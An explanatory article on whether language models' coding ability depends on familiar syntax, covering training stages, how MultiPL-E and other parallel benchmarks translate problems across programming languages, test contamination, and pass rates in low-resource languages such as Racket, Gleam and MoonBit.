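# Does AI coding skill depend on familiar syntax? Evidence from tests in many programming languages

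## What would it mean for reasoning to overfit to a language's syntax?

Large language models, which are trained to continue text, including code, write correct programs far more often in Python than in languages with little public code, even for the same problems. Researchers disagree about why. Some conclude that the models learned to reason about algorithms only in the notation most common in their training data, which they call overfitting to syntax. Another view is that the models reason well enough but have not learned the rarer language. Some languages may also be hard for anyone.

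### How a model learns to program

*Parallel-SFT* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the three stages of the standard training recipe. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous collection of text and public code. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a program, a machine runs it against test cases, and the pass or fail result is the reward used to adjust the model's weights.

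Python is strong at every stage of training. Sharma and Chopra (2026) counted public repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub by topic tag for *EsoLang-Bench*, a benchmark built on deliberately odd languages. They found 684,596 for Python, 648,084 for JavaScript, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, a language whose programs are plays. JavaScript is nearly level with Python, so the volume of code cannot be what sets Python apart. Python's lead is clearer in the later stages. The two collections of competition problems that Wu and colleagues used for fine-tuning hold mostly Python solutions. Reinforcement learning is not technically tied to Python, because tests that feed text in and compare the text that comes out work for any language. But five of the six established coding benchmarks in Sharma and Chopra's comparison use Python alone, so a developer who wants good scores has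 a reason to reward it. How far the leading companies do so can only be inferred, because outsiders cannot see their training data.

A language with plentiful public code is high-resource, one with limited code is low-resource, and one with almost none is no-resource. There are no agreed cut-offs. Wu and colleagues treat Go, PHP and Ruby as medium- or low-resource because they ranked 15th, 16th and 25th in a popularity index in December 2025, though all three are in everyday commercial use. The Shakespeare language has far less public code, with only 11 repositories.

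The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, with every test passed. Researchers often draw several programs per problem and average the results to get a steadier estimate, so a problem on which *c* of *n* programs pass counts as *c*/*n*. There is no partial credit, so a Racket program with a correct algorithm scores zero if it calls `len`, the Python name, instead of Racket's `length`.

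### One task in three languages

Take the job of adding up a list of numbers. In Python it looks like this:

```python
total = 0
for x in numbers:
    total = total + x
```

A practised Python programmer would just write `sum(numbers)`, which, as the University of Vermont's *Math and Python* points out to students, does exactly the same thing behind the scenes. Racket, a low-resource language of the Lisp family, has a comparable shortcut, which Racket's *Iterations and Comprehensions* lists next to `for/product` and `for/fold`:

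```racket
(for/sum ([x numbers]) x)
```

Brainfuck is an esoteric language, meaning a working language that its designer made odd or difficult on purpose. It has eight one-character commands, which move along a tape of memory cells and change them. Each cell usually holds a number from 0 to 255. An interpreter ignores every other character, so the English on the right does no harm:

```
,          read the first number into cell 0
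[          repeat until cell 0 holds zero
  [->+<]   pour cell 0 into cell 1 one unit at a time
  ,        read the next number into cell 0
]          end of the repeat
>.         step to cell 1 and output the total
```

The algorithm is the same in all three: keep a running total and add each number to it. Working that out is algorithmic reasoning. Surface familiarity is knowing a language's grammar, keywords, standard library and usual idioms, for example that Python marks the body of a loop by indentation or that Racket has `for/sum`. The solver must also express the algorithm in whatever primitives the language offers, and much of the disagreement comes from this step. It takes almost no effort in Python. Brainfuck can only add or subtract 1, so adding two numbers requires a loop that repeatedly subtracts 1 from one cell and adds 1 to its neighbour. Devising that loop takes a kind of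 reasoning that Python rarely requires.

The Brainfuck program above also leaves out work that real test cases require. It stops at the first zero in the list, its total wraps round after 255, and it reads and prints raw byte values instead of digits. One of Sharma and Chopra's tasks is to add just two integers, and its tests include "999 1", which should give 1000, and "-50 -25", which should give -75. A Brainfuck solution therefore has to turn characters into numbers, handle minus signs and spread large values over several cells, all of which Python does inside `int()` and `print()`.

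### Overfitting, and a stricter version of the claim

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold in new ones. The opposite is generalization, which *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) defines as applying patterns from the training data to unseen data. It notes that the classical theories of generalization all assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the old. By that standard, a model that solves new Python problems has not overfit. The claim about syntax concerns a different distribution, where the problems stay the same but the notation changes, so "failure to transfer" might be a more accurate term than "overfitting."

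*General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) still uses the word, stating that the reasoning of language models "overfits to the training data", and proposes a mechanism. Training a model to predict the next token rewards it for learning any correlation that lowers its error. A model that trains on strings such as 5+3=8 can partly succeed by learning which characters tend to follow others, without learning to add. Reasoning learned this way would be tied to particular notations.

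The claim that reasoning overfits to a language's syntax is worth arguing about only if it means that a model can know Racket and still fail in it. Such a model has the grammar, the library and the meaning of every symbol available to it, but cannot find or carry out an algorithm that it handles easily in Python. A model that fails because it lacks that knowledge has a different and much less interesting problem.

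### Three explanations of a lower score

The best evidence for the strict claim, *syntax-bound reasoning*, comes from tests that give the model the knowledge it might be missing. Han and colleagues gave six models from 2024 the full rules of Brainfuck, along with explained examples, and set tasks such as printing a two-letter word or sorting five elements. Average accuracy was about 12%. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead kept a familiar C-like notation, redefined `+` as subtraction, supplied the formal rules, and asked models what programs would do. The models knew the notation, and following the new rule only meant subtracting instead of adding, yet accuracy fell sharply under the altered rules.

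The rival account is *missing language knowledge*. An excellent programmer who has never seen Racket would score close to zero on a closed-book Racket exam, but nobody would doubt her grasp of algorithms. Even small gaps in knowledge can greatly reduce pass@1. If a program depends on twenty facts about the language and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, the whole program will be right only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), even if the algorithm is always correct. Putting the manual in the prompt does not rule out this account, because being able to consult a manual is not the same as being fluent in the language.

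Low scores could also reflect *intrinsic difficulty*. The summing task needs one word in Python and a page of pointer movements in Brainfuck, and human experts would surely score lower in Brainfuck too. This explanation is hard to dismiss for esoteric languages but much weaker for ordinary low-resource ones. Racket has lists, functions and arithmetic on numbers of any size, and its version of the sum is shorter than the Python loop, so if models do badly in Racket, the difficulty of the language can hardly explain much of it.

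The explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes something other than the language. In the table, a program has a syntactic error if it cannot be parsed, and a semantic error if it parses but crashes or fails a test.

| | Syntax-bound reasoning | Missing language knowledge | Intrinsic difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Semantic: wrong algorithms in well-formed programs | Syntactic errors, invented functions, Python habits; the plan is sound | Semantic: slips that multiply with program length; experts make them too |
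| Documentation in the prompt | Little help | Large help | Little help |
| Running code and using other tools | Help mainly by letting the model work in a familiar language | Help, since error messages teach the language | Help, since a machine can do the tedious part |
| A little training in the language | Slow gains, one type of problem at a time | Fast gains, across all types of problem | Some gain, then a ceiling below Python |
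| Familiar symbols with new meanings | Sharp fall, even with the rules supplied | Little change once the rules are supplied | Little change |

### Where the predictions coincide

All three explanations predict a lower score in a rare language, so a lower score alone can't distinguish between them. They also predict roughly the same worst-scoring languages, because the rarest languages are often the strangest. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that scarce data and unusual design compound each other in their benchmark. They think the evidence points mainly to scarcity, but say that establishing the cause would require something like training models on different amounts of an artificial mini-language that matches a known language in complexity.

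It is often hard to tell from an error why a model failed. If a Brainfuck program runs but prints the wrong number, the algorithm may be bad, but the model could just as easily have misunderstood one command or miscounted a single step in a long row of pointer moves. If documentation doesn't help, the model's reasoning may be tied to familiar syntax, or the language may be intrinsically hard. Those who blame missing knowledge can also still argue that in-context learning (picking something up from the prompt, with no change to the weights) is a poor substitute for practice.

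Results from models that use tools are even more ambiguous. Suppose a coding agent, a model that can run programs and revise its work over many steps, writes a Python script that prints the Brainfuck program. This form of metaprogramming keeps the model in familiar syntax, reduces what it needs to know about Brainfuck and lets Python do the counting, so all three camps can cite its success as evidence.

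Changing what symbols mean seems to be the cleanest of these tests, because the grammar stays familiar and the programs get no harder. Even so, a person who had to read `+` as minus for an hour would make mistakes out of habit, and those mistakes wouldn't show that she couldn't reason about arithmetic.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists would typically describe that person by separating competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when asked to show that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and argues that comparisons of people with machines had neglected it. For example, English speakers who say "I swimmed yesterday" still know how to conjugate "swim".

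The distinction is useful because it suggests experiments in which researchers remove the obstacle and test again. Infants drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity, but when psychologists show them objects that float without support, a test that doesn't require hand control, they stare longer, apparently surprised. In other cases, the failure persists. Chimpanzees cannot produce English speech sounds, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words but never the syntax, which made it much safer to conclude that he lacked the capacity for language. Giving a code model a manual, an interpreter or a little training in the language follows the same logic.

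Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to language models. They informally define a task demand as a feature of a test that poses challenges unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. They tested each ability with an easier method and a more demanding one. For word prediction, the easier method read off the probability that the model gave to the correct last word of a passage, while the more demanding one asked the model in a prompt which word was most likely to come next. Across 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the more demanding method generally gave lower scores, and the loss tended to be larger in smaller models. This interaction with size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities tested. In one model tested at several points in training, the easier method revealed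 abilities earlier. These models are small by present standards, but the pattern is a reason not to treat a weak model's failure in Racket as proof that it cannot reason.

Whether an unfamiliar programming language counts as a task demand depends on what the test is for. In Hu and Frank's arithmetic example, larger numbers make the test harder, whereas putting the sums in a story changes its task demands. Racket's grammar is likewise a task demand when the target is algorithmic reasoning, but it is part of what the test should measure if an employer wants working Racket. Firestone gives a similar example of people who speak only English and don't understand Mandarin. They do lack the relevant knowledge, but that isn't evidence about their ability to think.

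### Can the two be separated at all?

All of this assumes that reasoning and knowing the language are separate in a neural network, and they may not be. A language model uses a single set of weights for both, rather than separate modules, and it learned those weights from text where algorithms nearly always appeared already written in some language. Han and colleagues think this coupling of reasoning and knowledge is the underlying problem, and propose new architectures that keep knowledge in an external memory. *Teaching LLM to Reason* (2025) reports that models can write code for very simple tasks but struggle to reason through them in plain text, and concludes that they conflate patterns of reasoning with the forms those patterns take in code. According to *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, models can also fall anywhere on a spectrum between reasoning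 and pattern matching, depending on the structure of their training data.

The objection is a good one, but it doesn't rule out any of the three explanations. They are claims about how the score changes when someone supplies a manual, changes a symbol or adds training data. Those claims can be true or false whatever the network's internal structure, so none of them requires a separate Racket module in the weights. The objection does make training experiments harder to interpret. If a model improves after practice in Racket, it may have learned the language or learned to reason in it, and the score would look the same either way. Evidence from inside the network could help distinguish the two. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on equivalent programs in several languages made the model's internal representations of such programs more similar, so how far a model separates what a program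 does from how it is written seems to depend at least partly on its training.

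## How is one coding problem put into many programming languages?

A fair comparison of Python with Racket needs a parallel benchmark, which is a set of problems with the same content and tests in several programming languages. Building one by hand is slow and error-prone, since 500 problems in 18 languages make 9,000 versions. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) automated the job. This was feasible because the model being tested writes the solutions, so only the material around them needs translating, and that is much simpler than a whole program.

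### The Python originals

MultiPL-E starts from two collections of Python problems from 2021. HumanEval, from OpenAI, has 164 hand-written problems. Each consists of a function's first line, a description in English, usually a few examples, and tests that the model doesn't see. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Google, has 974 simpler problems, of which MultiPL-E uses about 400. *HumanEval-XL* (Peng, Chai and Li, 2024) reports an average of 7.7 tests per problem in HumanEval and 3.0 in MBPP, so a wrong program is more likely to pass in MBPP.

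The original MBPP prompts included the tests used to grade the answer. Cassano and colleagues removed them because they considered hidden tests a much better way to evaluate a model. Without the tests, the prompt no longer gave the function's name, so they added the function's first line, inferring the name and number of arguments from the tests.

### Translating a problem

For each target language, the team wrote a small compiler that translates the function's signature (its name and arguments), its type annotations, the examples in the description, and the unit tests. A separate tool adapts technical terms in the English text. The compilers average about 200 lines of code, though the Racket compiler has 38 and the Swift compiler has 479.

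Take HumanEval's problem 136, which is to find the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list. Here is the Python version, with a condensed description, a shortened function name and one of the 12 tests:

```python
def lsi(lst):
    """Return a tuple (a, b): the largest negative and the smallest
    positive integer in a list, with None for a missing one.
    >>> lsi([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7])
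    (None, 1)
    """
```

# hidden test
assert lsi([2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]) == (None, 1)
```

Under the published translation rules, the Racket version looks roughly like this:

```racket
#lang racket
; Return a list (a, b): the largest negative and the smallest
; positive integer in a list, with #f for a missing one.
; >>> (lsi (list 2 4 1 3 5 7))
; (list #f 1)
(define (lsi lst)

; hidden test
(check-equal? (lsi (list 2 4 1 3 5 7)) (list #f 1))
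```

The rules turn Python lists and tuples into Racket lists, and `None` into `#f`, Racket's false value. The examples keep Python's `>>>` prompt in every language because many languages have no such convention.

Rust is a statically typed language, which means that a programmer must declare what kind of value a function takes and returns before the program will compile:

```rust
/// Return a tuple (a, b): the largest negative and the smallest
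/// positive integer in a vector, with None for a missing one.
/// >>> lsi(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7])
/// (None, Some(1))
fn lsi(lst: Vec<isize>) -> (Option<isize>, Option<isize>) {

// hidden test
assert_eq!(lsi(vec![2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 7]), (None, Some(1)));
```

The Rust type `Option<isize>` stands for an integer that may be missing, so a plain 1 in the Python test has to become `Some(1)`. This translation requires type annotations, so Cassano and colleagues added them by hand to the few HumanEval problems that lacked them. MBPP had none, so they inferred its types from the values in the tests.

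The terminology tool replaces Python terms with the nearest terms in the target language, so "list" became "vector" in the Rust description. Perl has no true and false values, so its descriptions ask for 1 or an empty string. The tool doesn't change "integer" because the word often has its ordinary mathematical meaning.

Translating problems into some languages requires awkward choices. Programmers in R, a language for statistics, mostly use vectors, but vectors can't be nested or hold mixed types. The compiler therefore produces a vector when the values allow it and a list otherwise. In Bash, the command language of Unix systems, a list becomes a string with spaces between the items.

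### What was dropped, and what was added

Cassano and colleagues dropped three of the 164 HumanEval problems because the prompts contained Python helper functions, which a compiler that handles only signatures and tests can't translate. They rewrote two others that relied on random tests. Some typed languages are missing up to five more problems, which use types such as Python's `Any` that those languages lack. The method also requires inputs and outputs to be plain data such as numbers, strings and lists, so it can't test a function that returns another function. The team left out C and SQL because they have no natural equivalents of Python's data types.

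The first release of MultiPL-E covered 18 languages besides Python. The version history in the project's code repository, *MultiPL-E*, kept by Northeastern University's NUPRL lab, lists later additions such as OCaml and Elixir. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, put the total at 24. When they added Gleam and MoonBit, they judged another 6 HumanEval and 27 MBPP tasks too specific to Python. Only 154 HumanEval and 355 MBPP tasks remained in all nine languages they compared. Researchers who average over all the tasks available in each language are therefore comparing slightly different sets of tasks.

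The version history also records errors in the benchmark. One release fixed prompts and tests that had lowered scores in some typed languages, and this raised Java pass rates by about 2%.

### Cutting off, running and scoring an answer

The models of 2022 continued text without stopping at the end of an answer. When Cassano and colleagues gave InCoder, an open model of the time, only the first line of a function called `mean`, it wrote that function and then went on to the variance and the standard deviation. MultiPL-E therefore stops the model at strings that normally mark the start of something new, such as a line that begins with `def` in Python or with an opening parenthesis in Racket.

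In languages with curly braces, the signal is usually a closing brace at the start of a line. The cut removes that brace, so the file of tests has to put it back. EvalScope's *MultiPL-E MBPP* shows a C++ problem whose tests begin with this stray brace. Testers have also adapted the benchmark to chat models. The prompt in EvalScope's version includes an instruction to write the complete code inside a marked block, which makes the end of the answer easier to find.

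A script then joins the prompt, the answer and the tests into one program, compiles it if necessary, and runs it with a time limit. The program runs inside a container, an isolated environment that protects the machine from the model's code. Each run gets a label such as success, syntax error, exception or timeout.

For problem 136, Codex, OpenAI's code model of the time, wrote a program that put the negative and positive numbers in separate lists and replaced either list with `None` if it was empty. The program then took the maximum of the negatives and the minimum of the positives without checking for `None`, so it crashed on lists with no negatives. It passed a test with numbers of both kinds but scored zero because of the crashes.

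Cassano and colleagues drew 200 answers per problem to estimate pass@1 and found that the estimate stabilized after about 20. The project's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *multipl-e* reproduces, recommend 20 answers per problem and warn that results will vary by more than 1% with fewer.

### How equal are the versions?

The design keeps the problem and the tests the same, which rules out the simplest objection to comparing languages, that one language got easier questions. But the same problem can still be harder in one language than in another. In Rust, taking the maximum of an empty sequence returns `None`, which is what problem 136 requires. In Python or Racket, it raises an error unless the programmer handles that case. The pitfall Codex hit in Python is therefore almost absent in Rust, although a Rust programmer has to know about ownership and `Option` to write anything that compiles.

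The prompts differ too. Cassano and colleagues varied them one feature at a time and measured the effect on Codex's pass@1:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on Codex (2022) |
|---|---|
| TypeScript: replace precise types with `Any` | −2.5 points |
| Python: remove the type annotations | No significant effect |
| Racket: multi-line instead of single-line comments | +1.9 points |
| PHP: multi-line instead of single-line comments | −3.1 points |
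| Perl: omit the lines that name the function's arguments | −8 points |

Across all the languages, adapting Python terms had a small but statistically significant benefit. Removing the examples clearly hurt performance, but writing them in the target language's notation instead of Python's made no significant difference. These results come from a model that is long out of date, and newer models may be less sensitive to such changes. They are still a reason not to draw strong conclusions from a difference of two or three points between languages, since a change of comment style can produce one as large.

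The prompts for base models also never name the target language, so the model has to infer it from the syntax, the terms and the examples. Codex often answered Racket problems with Markdown, a notation for formatting text, probably because the opening line `#lang racket` looks like a Markdown heading. These answers count as Racket failures even though the model never attempted the problem in Racket. Testers of chat models can easily avoid this problem by naming the language in the prompt.

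The problems favour Python in a less visible way, because people wrote them with Python's data types in mind and used tuples and dictionaries wherever these were convenient in Python. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on MultiPL-E, say of a related project in *Agnostics* that mapping Python's types onto another language can lead to "peculiar, unidiomatic translations". Cassano and colleagues warn more broadly that people use Bash and Rust for very different jobs, so a score on small interview-style functions may not predict how useful a model is in either.

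The design also does not equalize the length of the answers. A language that needs more lines for the same algorithm gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and pass@1 does not correct for that. Compilers also reject some programs that would have run correctly, which could in principle count against typed languages. However, when the team ran Codex's TypeScript programs without type-checking, the pass rate did not change significantly, so most of the rejected programs were wrong. The quality of compiler error messages varies a lot between languages, but it does not affect a single attempt because the model never sees the messages. It matters once a coding agent can read them and try again.

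### Other ways to build the benchmark

*McEval* (2024) covers 40 languages, far more than MultiPL-E, with about 50 tasks in each. But as Giagnorio and colleagues point out, the tasks differ between languages, so a lower score in Racket could mean that its tasks were harder. They built a shared version, McEval-Hard, from the 385 McEval tasks labelled hard. They removed tasks that lacked tests, were duplicates, or were too closely tied to their original language, then translated the remaining 227 into nine languages.

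For Gleam and MoonBit, researchers used ChatGPT to draft the translations and then checked everything by hand. The drafts of the tests needed major fixes because ChatGPT was barely competent in either language. Gleam's creator reviewed 50 of the translated tasks and suggested mostly stylistic changes. This method takes far more labour than translating with a compiler, but a human translator can handle tasks that a 200-line compiler can't.

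HumanEval-XL also varies the natural language of the prompt. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate the English descriptions into 22 other languages and back, and discarded any problem whose back-translation still differed too much from the original after three attempts. That left 80 problems in 12 programming languages and 23 natural languages, or 22,080 prompts. This lets researchers test whether a model fails because it misread the task. GPT-4's average score in Python stayed between 77.6% and 78.8% whether the descriptions were in well-resourced languages such as French or less-resourced ones such as Tagalog. Individual languages differed more, with 71% for Greek and 81% for Vietnamese, but that is a difference of only eight problems out of 80.

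Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues avoid translation almost entirely. Their Ag-LiveCodeBench-X uses 499 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection to which its makers keep adding new problems. Each solution is a complete program that reads and prints text, so a single checker can test every language by feeding in the input and comparing the program's output with the expected output. Adding a language takes four or five lines of configuration, and OCaml and Fortran took less than an hour each.

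The method has its own drawback, because every solution must handle input and output. R has three interfaces for this but only one portable way to read standard input, which Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had to explain in the prompt when they trained models in R. A model that could otherwise solve the problems in R can still fail all of them by reading the input incorrectly. The problems can also retain Python conventions. In an MBPP problem that the team converted to this format for training, the program must print `True` or `False`, as Python does by default, whereas Lua prints `true` or `false`.

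The main advantage of Ag-LiveCodeBench-X is that it is harder than MultiPL-E, which had already become too easy for the best models when Ag-LiveCodeBench-X was released. If a model solves nearly every problem in every language, a benchmark can't show much of a gap between languages. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues described their own benchmark as still challenging for leading models in February 2026.

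### Leaked problems and the Python score

The Python problems in HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021. If a model saw them and their solutions during training, which researchers call contamination, its Python score is too high and Python's lead over other languages may be too large. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in Python and 50% in Racket without memorization, but has memorized Python solutions to a fifth of them. It will score 68% in Python (all of that fifth, plus 60% of the rest), so the measured gap will be 18 points instead of 10.

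Test problems often leak into training data, though estimates of how often depend heavily on the method. Riddell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, found 12.2% of HumanEval in The Pile and 18.9% in The Stack, two public collections of training data. They reported that removing the leaked problems did not change how models ranked. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024), however, found different rankings on contaminated and uncontaminated test sets.

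*MHPP* (2024) used a leak-detection tool that flagged 65.4% of MBPP's test problems, perhaps because the crowd workers who wrote them were allowed to consult the web. The paper also traced about 19% of the errors of strong models such as GPT-4 to faults in the problems. A compiler will copy any such fault into all its target languages, which lowers every score but does not necessarily change the gap between languages.

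Cassano and colleagues considered the danger of contamination in 2022 and thought the effect negligible. Their translations were new, so Codex could not have seen them, but it did as well in JavaScript as in Python. This is good evidence that leaks had not given Python a large advantage over JavaScript, but weaker evidence that they had no effect, since a model that has learned a solution in Python might be able to write it in JavaScript too. Contamination would then raise both scores and leave the gap between them about right. It exaggerates the gap only to the extent that what the model remembers is tied to Python, which is close to the question the benchmark was meant to help answer.

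Besides exact copies, training data can contain semantic duplicates of test problems, which are texts that pose or solve the same task in different words or code. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for these in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. For example, one MBPP problem asks for code to flatten a nested list. Its reference solution uses a stack, while a document in the training data does the same job with a function that calls itself. The team searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, and all of its later training data. They then used another language model to judge the closest matches. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate. Developers normally remove test problems with filters that look for matching strings, but all the methods the team tried caught only 0.57% of the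 MBPP duplicates combined.

To measure the effect, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the MBPP problems and tested it on both halves and on HumanEval:

| Fine-tuning data | MBPP, duplicated half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates in Python | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
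| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Exact copies helped mainly with the copied problems. Reworded copies also raised the score on problems the model had not been trained on, and the largest gain was on HumanEval, a different benchmark. Each figure has a standard error of between 3 and 4 points, so the sizes of the gains are approximate. The team called the HumanEval gain surprising, as they had expected that score to stay about the same, like the scores on their comparison benchmarks in two other domains.

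A strong Python score can thus partly reflect practice on very similar Python problems, even after a developer has carefully removed the originals from the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned model in other programming languages. If the 12-point gain on HumanEval appeared only in Python, the gap between Python and Racket would widen by 12 points without any change in the model's ability in Racket. If the gain carried over to Racket in full, the gap would stay the same. This would be easy to test, since translated versions of HumanEval already exist.

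Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, deliberately use problems that overlap with the training data: 77 textbook algorithms that any large model has almost certainly seen, in seven languages from Python to Rust. They distinguish synthesis (working out a solution the model has not seen) from retrieval (rebuilding a known algorithm from memory) and recitation (replaying stored text). Fifteen models, nearly all with between 7 and 34 billion parameters, passed only 41.2% of the 599 problems.

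Exposure to an algorithm is evidently not enough to reproduce it, at least for models of that size, so a model may fail a problem that was in its training data. The scoring is strict, however. One model found all the right connections in a network but failed because it did not sort them before printing. The pass rate also can't show whether a model retrieved an algorithm or reasoned its way to it. Maveli and colleagues assume retrieval because the algorithms are famous. They add that ten models' versions of one algorithm fell into a fast group and a slow group, matching two known implementations, but a programmer working from first principles could easily arrive at either.

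Their most useful result for comparing languages is that the form of the input affects pass rates. The same network can be given as a list of connections or as a table with a row and a column for each point. Switching from the list to the table lowered pass rates by more than 10 percentage points for the same model and algorithm. A drop of that size between two languages would look like an effect of syntax, but here the data layout caused it.

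## How far do scores fall where training data is scarce?

Codex was the strongest model that Cassano and colleagues ran on MultiPL-E in 2022. It solved 45.9% of the HumanEval problems in Python at the first attempt. Its JavaScript score was 2.3 points higher, which could easily be chance, and the team found no reliable difference between Python and C++, Scala or TypeScript either. On MBPP, Codex scored 60.3% in Python, and this was higher than its score in every other language by a statistically significant margin.

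The team sorted the languages into four classes, from high-frequency to niche, using their share of GitHub activity and their rank in the TIOBE popularity index. Codex and the two weaker models in the study, CodeGen and InCoder, all did best in the high-frequency class, but some languages did not fit this pattern. Lua, a small scripting language with only 0.2% of GitHub activity, was classed as niche, yet it was Codex's ninth-best language out of 19. Scala was in the low-frequency class, yet Codex did about as well in it as in Python. CodeGen's developers had given it extra training in six languages, and it did best in the five of them that MultiPL-E includes. It also did well in TypeScript, which was not among the six but is essentially JavaScript with types added.

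Language features explained little of the difference in scores. Having to declare types made no overall difference to Codex's scores, and neither did the kind of data a problem used, such as lists or true/false values. Codex did badly on problems with tuples in many languages, some of which lack tuples, but it did well on those problems in JavaScript, which also lacks them.

Cassano and colleagues also compared pass rates with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of existing code. Codex's perplexity was highest in JavaScript and TypeScript, even though they were two of its best languages for writing correct programs. The perplexity figures came from another team and probably from an older version of Codex, and JavaScript code may just be more varied than most. Still, the comparison is a reason not to equate familiarity with how a language looks with skill in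 it.

### Scores against training data

OpenAI never published Codex's training data, so a language's popularity had to serve as a proxy for how much of its code the model had seen. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2024) measured the amount directly for StarCoderBase, an open model with 15 billion parameters trained on code from a public collection, The Stack. With duplicate files removed, The Stack has 64 GB of Python, about 1 GB of OCaml, and about 0.5 GB of Racket and the related language Scheme combined. The model's MultiPL-E scores generally rose with a language's share of the training data.

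This is better evidence than a popularity ranking, but it is still a correlation, and the languages differ in many other ways. Languages with a lot of public code also tend to resemble one another, so a model that learns JavaScript also learns much of TypeScript. The benchmark's translation from Python may also work less well for languages with little public code.

### Nine languages, from Python to MoonBit

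Giagnorio and colleagues extended the comparison to languages with almost no training data. They tested four models from 2024 and early 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and two open models from Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and Qwen 3 32B. The high-resource languages were Python and Java, the low-resource ones were R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket, and the no-resource ones were Gleam and MoonBit. Gleam's first stable version appeared in March 2024, and MoonBit's compiler became available in December 2024. Training data for OpenAI's two models ends in October 2023, and for Qwen 2.5 Coder in March 2024. Alibaba has not given a date for Qwen 3. Before March 2024, GitHub had 560 repositories in Gleam and 7 in MoonBit.

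Each model got a description of the task and the first line of the function, with no documentation and no examples of the language. Each model attempted all 736 tasks ten times in each of the nine languages, for a total of 66,240 programs. The average pass@1 was 79% in the high-resource languages, 62% in the low-resource ones and 9% in Gleam and MoonBit.

The table gives the scores of the two OpenAI models, rounded to whole percentages. The languages are ordered by their number of public GitHub repositories in July 2025. HE is HumanEval and Hard is McEval-Hard.

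| Language | Repositories | GPT-4o: HE | MBPP | Hard | o3-mini: HE | MBPP | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 91 | 85 | 78 | 97 | 84 | 89 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 84 | 76 | 59 | 93 | 73 | 86 |
| R | 981,000 | 64 | 65 | 55 | 74 | 67 | 80 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 82 | 71 | 65 | 84 | 67 | 69 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 64 | 67 | 54 | 87 | 76 | 84 |
| Julia | 81,000 | 72 | 74 | 52 | 84 | 78 | 73 |
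| Racket | 22,200 | 60 | 64 | 32 | 80 | 67 | 52 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 8 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| MoonBit | 400 | 13 | 17 | 1 | 7 | 15 | 1 |

On McEval-Hard, the four models' scores ranged from 59% to 89% in the high-resource languages, from 27% to 84% in the low-resource languages, and from 0% to 1% in Gleam and MoonBit.

Even the 5% to 20% that the models scored in Gleam and MoonBit on the easier benchmarks probably overstates their skill in those languages. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a cube. The prompt already contains the MoonBit line that names the function and its argument, so the model only has to add `return l * l * l;`, which would also work in Java or Rust. Because MoonBit resembles other languages, a model can solve this task with syntax learned from them. That approach stops working once a program needs a loop, a library call or handling of missing values.

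The gap between high- and low-resource languages also depends on the benchmark. Averaged over the four models, it is about 12 points on MBPP, 19 on HumanEval and 22 on McEval-Hard. For GPT-4o, the difference between Python and Racket grows from 21 points on MBPP to 45 on McEval-Hard. The difference may grow because harder tasks usually need longer programs, in which small gaps in a model's knowledge of Racket add up. It may also grow because harder tasks demand more reasoning, and models may reason less well in an unfamiliar notation. The increase alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

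### Where the amount of data is a poor guide

Lua has about half as many repositories as R, but the models scored higher in Lua than in R in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was o3-mini on McEval-Hard. Julia has about a twelfth as many repositories as R, but the models scored higher in Julia in ten of the 12. On MBPP, three of the four models also scored higher in Julia than in Java, which has 230 times as many repositories as Julia.

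Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its similarity to Python. That explanation makes sense, and it would apply to Julia too. A model that knows `for`, `if`, `return` and how to build a list step by step can use nearly all of that knowledge in Lua or Julia by changing a few words. R allows the same style, but idiomatic R works on whole columns of data at once.

R's low scores may have other causes. MultiPL-E translates Python lists into code that can look odd to anyone used to ordinary R. People also mostly use R for statistics, so a million repositories of data analysis may contain few small functions like those in these benchmarks. Repository counts are a crude measure of relevant training data, and a language's rank by repositories only roughly predicts its score.

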